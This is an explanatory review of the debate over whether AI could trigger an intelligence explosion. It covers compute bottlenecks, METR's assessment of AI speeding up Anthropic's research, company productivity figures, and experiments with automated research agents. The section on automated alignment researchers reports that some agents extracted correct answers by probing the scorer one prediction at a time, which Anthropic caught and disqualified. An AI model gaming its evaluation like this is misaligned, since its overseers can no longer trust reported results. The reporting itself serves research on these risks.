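| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The elasticity makes little difference with ten times the thinking but an enormous difference with unlimited thinking, when a small error near 1 changes the maximum speed from 32 to over a thousand. These maximum speeds also leave out diminishing returns, which would slow progress further near the cap.

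The research group Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software-only explosion, citing an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Davidson's reconstruction of the argument, that value would cap AI software progress at about six times its current speed.

Davidson replied that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase the supply of thinking by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cited a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. AI researchers can also often learn from small models, while a washing-machine factory cannot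 test its ideas on miniature machines.

Davidson also argued that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Critics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson pointed out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If they were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he saw no sign that it had.

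That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it does not rule out 0.8. Davidson thought the elasticity probably lies between about 0.83 and 1, partly because he found a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible. He drew on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking, but his judgement is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen. He estimated a 10–40% chance that better software alone could, in less than a year and despite limited computing, deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing.

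### What company data show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards computing, that would suggest computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

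On this test they can, since the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1. Chips would then be no obstacle to an explosion, and whether one happened would depend on the returns to research, r.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which counted experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw computing. Because those models grew so quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and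 in that case human researchers could cause one without AI.

Nobody can tell from these data which version is right. The weakest data are the figures for research computing, which companies rarely publish. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in their second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of its research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, but a change in the ratio over time could badly distort the results.

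The other data are rough too. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing a different way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compare the teams' progress. A much cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

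### Physical limits

Thorstad expects any route to better AI to run into resource and physical limits, as chips have. Packing more transistors onto a chip requires more electricity and produces more heat, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Defenders accept that such limits exist, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* examines how far away they are. If the limits are a million times above today's level, they would do little to slow progress over the next few years. A software-only intelligence explosion also wouldn't need better chips, so the end of Moore's law would not prevent one.

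Software also has limits, and Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible because people have worked on them for so long. Language models show little sign of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach long before any limit on intelligence itself. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what another design could do with the same computing power. Training data also leave out a great deal, such as knowledge that nobody has put into words. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in nearly perfect reasoning.

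### Does more computing bring much more intelligence?

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence does rise this slowly, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing.

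A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives a simple mathematical version of this worry. If the speed at which a machine improves itself rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T would grow roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line.

Part of the evidence for a slowdown depends on the choice of scale. As the previous section explained, progress in chess is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning. Defenders of the hypothesis also reply, more directly, that their argument does not require intelligence to rise in step with computing. The commenter on *Summary* argued that AI need only supply vastly more research labour than people do.

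This reply assumes that a million copies of an AI are worth about as much as a million researchers. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who wrote *Rebooting the singularity* with Davidson, defended the assumption in an online discussion of the paper. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could copy Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start with the same ideas and training, he argued, but they could retrain and think of new things, as people do. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to settle for weaker candidates as it hired more of them.

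A critic in the discussion accepted this for a few copies but not for a whole company. A firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and scientific progress often comes from people who disagree. In the equation from the previous section, copies of one AI would then have a lower λ than a human workforce, and so a lower r. The historical estimates of r are based on human researchers, so they cannot show whether this is true. Companies could reduce the problem by running several different models or giving copies different training, but it is unclear how much that would help.

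### Learning from the world

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a mind's body, tools and culture, and on the problems its surroundings present, as well as on the brain or program itself. In his view, improving the brain alone would soon stop helping because the environment would become the limit. Chollet later defined intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. Even by that definition, a faster learner can run out of useful experience.

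This objection may be weakest in AI research. Much of what an AI researcher needs is code, data and chips, which an AI can work with directly. A change to a training method can produce a measurable result within hours or days, whereas a biologist, however intelligent, may have to wait months for cells to grow or years for a clinical trial to end.

AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research without improving as much elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the wider economy but don't improve algorithms. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while broad capabilities rose much more slowly, because training data for work outside AI research remained scarce.

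They admit that the split is too simple. Progress might be fastest wherever a computer can easily check the answer, which includes much of programming and mathematics as well as AI research. Fast progress could also spread to other fields in time, for example if AI researchers found ways for models to learn from much less data. Still, the distinction weakens the usual argument that an explosion in AI research would rapidly transform everything else.

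### Naam's estimate

Naam (2026) combines several of these objections in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, arguing that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that progress takes exponentially more resources to sustain, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the current pace. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

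In September 2026, he published his argument that progress shows no sign of accelerating. Two months later, METR reported the near-doubling in the pace of Anthropic's models, which weakens his argument but does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself.

Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their rough calculation gives a much smaller gap. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Gaining one point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more effort. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. From engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9%, and they think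 it is rising. By these estimates, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger, rather than five or ten times.

Even that result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally rose 100-fold in six months. More effort for the same progress would mean lower returns and a higher threshold. The calculation supports Naam's view that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but it gives little support for a gap as large as he describes.

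### A shorter, bounded acceleration

The objections would affect an intelligence explosion in different ways. A shortage of chips for experiments limits its speed. Progress might jump to five or ten times its earlier pace and then stop accelerating, or slow down again as ideas get harder to find. Physical limits and the best possible algorithms restrict how capable AI can become, but they allow very fast progress up to that point. Tasks that only people can do may only delay the start, until AI learns to do them. The slow collection of real-world data could hold back medicine or manufacturing for years while AI research itself advanced quickly.

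Many in this debate take positions between the extremes. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews philosophers' criticisms and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI enough within a short time to matter for safety. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts a year or more of rapid progress but questions whether models will keep accelerating on their own.

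Davidson's own forecast also has a limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he does not expect AI progress, averaged over a year, to reach thirty times its recent pace without a major change in how AI works.

Thorstad's arguments do not rule out a bounded acceleration. He says economic claims weaker than the singularity hypothesis deserve serious consideration, although he finds them highly contentious. He and the defenders disagree more sharply about what a bounded acceleration would mean for safety. Thorstad argues that slower growth makes it harder for one AI system to dominate the world, because rivals would have more time to compete and society would have more time to respond. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one. The time available would depend on the pace. At ten times the recent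 rate, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

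## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Published estimates of the speedup range from about 1.3 to 12 times, mostly because they measure different things. A company can count the code its engineers produce, ask its researchers how much faster they work, or track how quickly its models improve. An engineer who writes eight times as much code does not finish eight times as many projects, and finishing more projects does not improve a company's models proportionally. The singularity hypothesis depends on how quickly the models improve, and it is hard to tell how much AI contributes to that pace.

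### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, contains several internal figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, the shared body of programs its staff work on. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a programming agent called Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction instead compares it with the years 2021–2025.)

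The 80% figure measures how much of the code Claude writes, not how much time anyone saves. If an engineer spends an hour checking a change that would have taken an hour to write, the change still counts as Claude's but saves no time. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. If a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let her do twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests that the other work limits researchers much less than in this example. Using standard economic models, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled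 what Anthropic's researchers get done. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. One reader of Kwa's note replied that teams can now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which is sensible because AI also makes low-priority work worth doing. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic did not save four years of work because nobody would have spent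 that long on them.

Tests of the models themselves show faster gains. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. This is strong evidence that AI can outperform people at improving something a computer can time, but most research lacks such a clear target.

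Another test comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session with Claude in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence of who has better judgement overall. The rise between models is more informative, although it also depends on Claude's ability to judge such choices.

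### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has published more about how much work its researchers give to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Spending per researcher has also risen, and by November the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Both figures measure how much AI the company uses, and they could rise because agents have become more useful or because researchers have become less careful about which jobs are worth running.

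The follow-up post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports results as well as usage. OpenAI estimated that, of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

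Doubling the success rate in seven months is a large improvement, but the rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the rate rises even if the models haven't changed. If they start giving agents harder tasks, the rate understates the models' progress. Agents are also better at some tasks than others, and by Amdahl's law, the tasks they can't do limit how much they speed up a whole project. If a team's agents can watch a training run but can't write the code it needs next, the team still has to wait for a person.

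### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

The best-known evidence that self-reports can be unreliable comes from a trial METR ran with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took about 20% longer with it, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

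AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is no guide to their current effect. A larger experiment that began in August 2025 found a small average speed-up of about 6%, but METR, which ran it, no longer trusts the method. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR (2026) thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. As AI becomes more useful, researchers find it harder to recruit people willing to work without it.

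METR tried a cheaper method on seven of its own technical staff. It collected 5,305 records of their work with Claude Code in January 2026, had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer, and compared those estimates with the time the staff spent. METR (2026) found time savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. These figures cover only tasks people chose to do with Claude Code, so they don't measure how much faster anyone's whole job became.

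People's estimates also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. That trial doesn't show how much people at Anthropic or OpenAI overestimate their gains today, but it is a good reason not to treat a reported fourfold gain as a measurement.

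### Longer tasks

Outside tests avoid the problem of self-reports. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to Anthropic's essay, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

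The horizon has also been doubling more quickly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it at 4 and 4.5 months.

This is evidence that AI progress has sped up, but not that AI caused it. The acceleration began in 2024, when agents were too weak to do much research, so something else must have started it. Mythos Preview is also near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are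 getting harder to measure.

Even a perfect measurement would be hard to turn into a forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure how much AI speeds up a frontier company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic offered access, and METR controlled the methods and conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks.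 METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. It did not test the unreleased models.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic had never released and dated them by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them. This matters because a company's best model may be helping with research months before the public sees it. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, and nearly twice as fast afterwards, by about 29 points a year.

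The result depends heavily on how METR analysed the data:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

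The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row matters more, because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest benchmark tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, solving them counts as more progress. At the bottom of the range in that row, there is almost no acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure is lower when all developers are included, which METR said may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

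METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence that it could not publish, and its team was not unanimous. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a checkable result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this restriction and reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at open-ended work.

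### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause, and it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

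The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more of them. Others give an agent ten ideas at once to build and test, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. However, one interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

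Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can see the curve behind the 1.9 estimate but must rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. The public version also leaves out the evidence against training compute as the cause.

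METR is more independent than a company reporting on itself, but not fully so. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety work and making models more capable.

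The assessment corrected the public record in one respect. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

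### Other reasons for a steeper line

METR's line could have become steeper without much help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. That speedup coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup at the time. The doubling in late 2025 may therefore be Anthropic getting the same one-time gain a year later.

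This is a strong objection because it explains why each company sped up only once. Future data could also test it, since a new training method would make the line steeper once and leave it straight, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should keep making it steeper. A year of scores from one company is too little data to tell the two apart.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by improvement at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones, which continued along the steeper line.

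The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but later suggested that more computing for experiments might also be speeding up progress. METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computing used for training. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips, and that it would be strange if Anthropic had not done so. In a model he borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, if experimental computing grew at twice its trend rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. He expects the extra computing to matter roughly as much as AI's help.

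If he is right, AI may still have prompted the company to buy or reassign those chips. But an acceleration that needs more and more chips is not a software-only explosion, and it can last only as long as the company can keep adding them.

### Are researchers really ten times faster?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because they are only one input. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the size of the gap in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Her argument has three steps:

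1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computing. If computing keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental computing stays on trend, the speed-up of researchers has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.
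3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps around 10 times.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls answered with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

The second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and experiments. If the elasticity is lower, researchers would have to be even faster to explain the same speedup. At 0.5, even unlimited thinking would only double the speed, so AI could not have made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast just by helping researchers. METR's finding suggests either that experiments limit research less than some critics think, or that AI was not the main cause of the speedup.

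Tadepalli doubts that researchers have sped up by nearly that much, or even by a factor of seven. He calculates that a company whose AI made each researcher seven times faster would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing, than give up that AI. The 98% figure assumes that making every researcher n times faster is worth as much as having n² times as many, because larger teams duplicate work. With the AI, one in 49 researchers, or about 2%, could then do as much research as the full staff without it.

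When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to use the company's best AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli uses the same rule to convert these answers to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. He thinks the true effect is somewhat larger.

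Asking people what they would give up is better than asking for a multiple because it makes them consider a concrete trade-off. But the comparison with Anthropic is not exact. OpenAI's question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the answers are still guesses about a hypothetical choice. Tadepalli's explanations are also incomplete. A 1.11-fold gain from AI and a 1.24-fold gain from more experimental computing multiply to about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate with all developers included but is well below 1.9. The rest must come from AI helping more than the OpenAI survey suggests, experimental computing growing even faster, or another factor, such as the late arrival of reasoning training.

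### From acceleration to explosion

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, drew the boldest conclusion from METR's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This roughly follows from METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The scenario did not reach that pace until about April 2027, so they concluded that reality was five months ahead of it.

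They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

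| Method | Forecast for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The help AI gives per point on the capability index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates keep rising | Late 2027 |
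| Speed-ups reported by staff keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them use Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate of the acceleration. The February date also moves later if the speed-up in May 2026 was only 1.2-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. This could mean that the model was too cautious or that the new estimate is too high, but the group mainly looked for faults in its model.

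Tadepalli's main reply is that METR's report covers AI research and offers no evidence about the step from there to superintelligence. People who expect missing data or hard-to-check tasks to delay that step could accept all of METR's findings without changing their minds. He also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals even though its internal models were apparently weaker. That should have been difficult if better internal AI were already decisive, though DeepMind's progress may also reflect strengths unrelated to AI's help.

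Tom Davidson also draws a more limited conclusion than the AI Futures Project. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that the METR report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. The report suggests that more capable models add much more research labour than he had thought. It provides less evidence about whether experiments will become a bottleneck later, or how much capability each further increase in research effort will bring. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which he believes is already more than society can handle.

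Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about whether the growth of computing sped up, a question Anthropic could settle. Davidson thinks the report rules out the strictest bottleneck views because the supply of research labour sped up while the growth of computing did not. Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that computing for experiments grew faster than before. METR saw much of the company's data on what goes into its research, but the public version omits the key figures, 凤凰网 reports.

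## Can AI systems do original AI research without people?

Even at the companies where AI speeds up research most, people choose what to study. To keep improving without people, AI would need research taste as well as the ability to run experiments that someone else specifies.

AI systems already do some specified work on real products. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model called Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage after a network has learned to predict text. Sol's instructions were loose, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the model doesn't mention this work, so outsiders can't easily tell how much Sol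 decided for itself.

### Research with a score to improve

The most impressive controlled result comes from Anthropic, on an AI safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The problem stands in for people overseeing AI that is smarter than they are. A method scores 0% if the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

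In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adapting four existing methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum.

The two percentages come from an uneven contest. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this made the final test partly a practice test. Some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted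 these tricks.

Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 97%. The agents' best method scored 94% on mathematics problems and 47% on programming problems, which was still about double what people had achieved. Their second-best method scored 75% on mathematics but made the programming results worse.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 78% in the original experiment. They suspect they applied it badly, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the 97% method would work on a large model. It does show that success on models small enough to retrain in under two hours doesn't guarantee success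 on a commercial one.

Besides the problem and the scoring rule, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The agents in Anthropic's experiment improved other models, whereas *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a research agent could improve itself by rewriting its own code. The researchers work at Weco AI, which sells such agents. Their system, AIDE², changes only the harness and not the language model. The harness is the program around the model, and it decides which ideas to try, what the model sees and when to check its results.

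AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of AI engineering tasks with a fixed budget, and the system grades its solutions on data the agent never sees. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades and rewrites the first agent's code. If the rewritten agent gets a higher grade, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The new agent divided its effort among several strategies, whereas the original kept refining its best solution so far. It also replaced the full history of its attempts with a short summary, which left more of the budget for new attempts. On four outside benchmarks, it matched or beat the human-designed agent, even on weather forecasting, which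 was not among the tasks used to select the rewrites.

These gains are real, but they don't show that self-improvement speeds up. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with wider gaps after the first two. One repeat run produced only two accepted rewrites, and another produced four. The version from step 47 also beat the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks.

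More importantly, the human-designed agent made every rewrite. The improved agent never took over that job, as recursive self-improvement would require. Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately, in what they call an "ignition test". They started from the step-47 agent and let either that agent or the human-designed one propose 50 further rewrites, running each version three times. The average final grade was 0.780 when the step-47 agent proposed the rewrites and 0.782 when the human-designed agent did.

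The self-improved agent reached roughly its final level after 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed one. It may have improved faster, but three runs are too few to tell. Its average barely rose during the last 30 steps, which suggests that gains from rewriting the harness level off when the model inside can't change. A frontier company could also replace the model, so its gains might not level off in the same way.

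This is still what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-improvement. Their survey found that such methods work best where there is a strict check, such as a proof checker, and worst where a model has to rely on its own evaluation of its work.

### Tests of open-ended research

Some developers have tested whether AI can write whole research papers by submitting its papers to conferences for review. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. This is weak evidence because reviewing at AI conferences is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the largest, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

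Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked the researchers behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to give their research questions to an AI agent and review the paper it wrote. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing for experiments.

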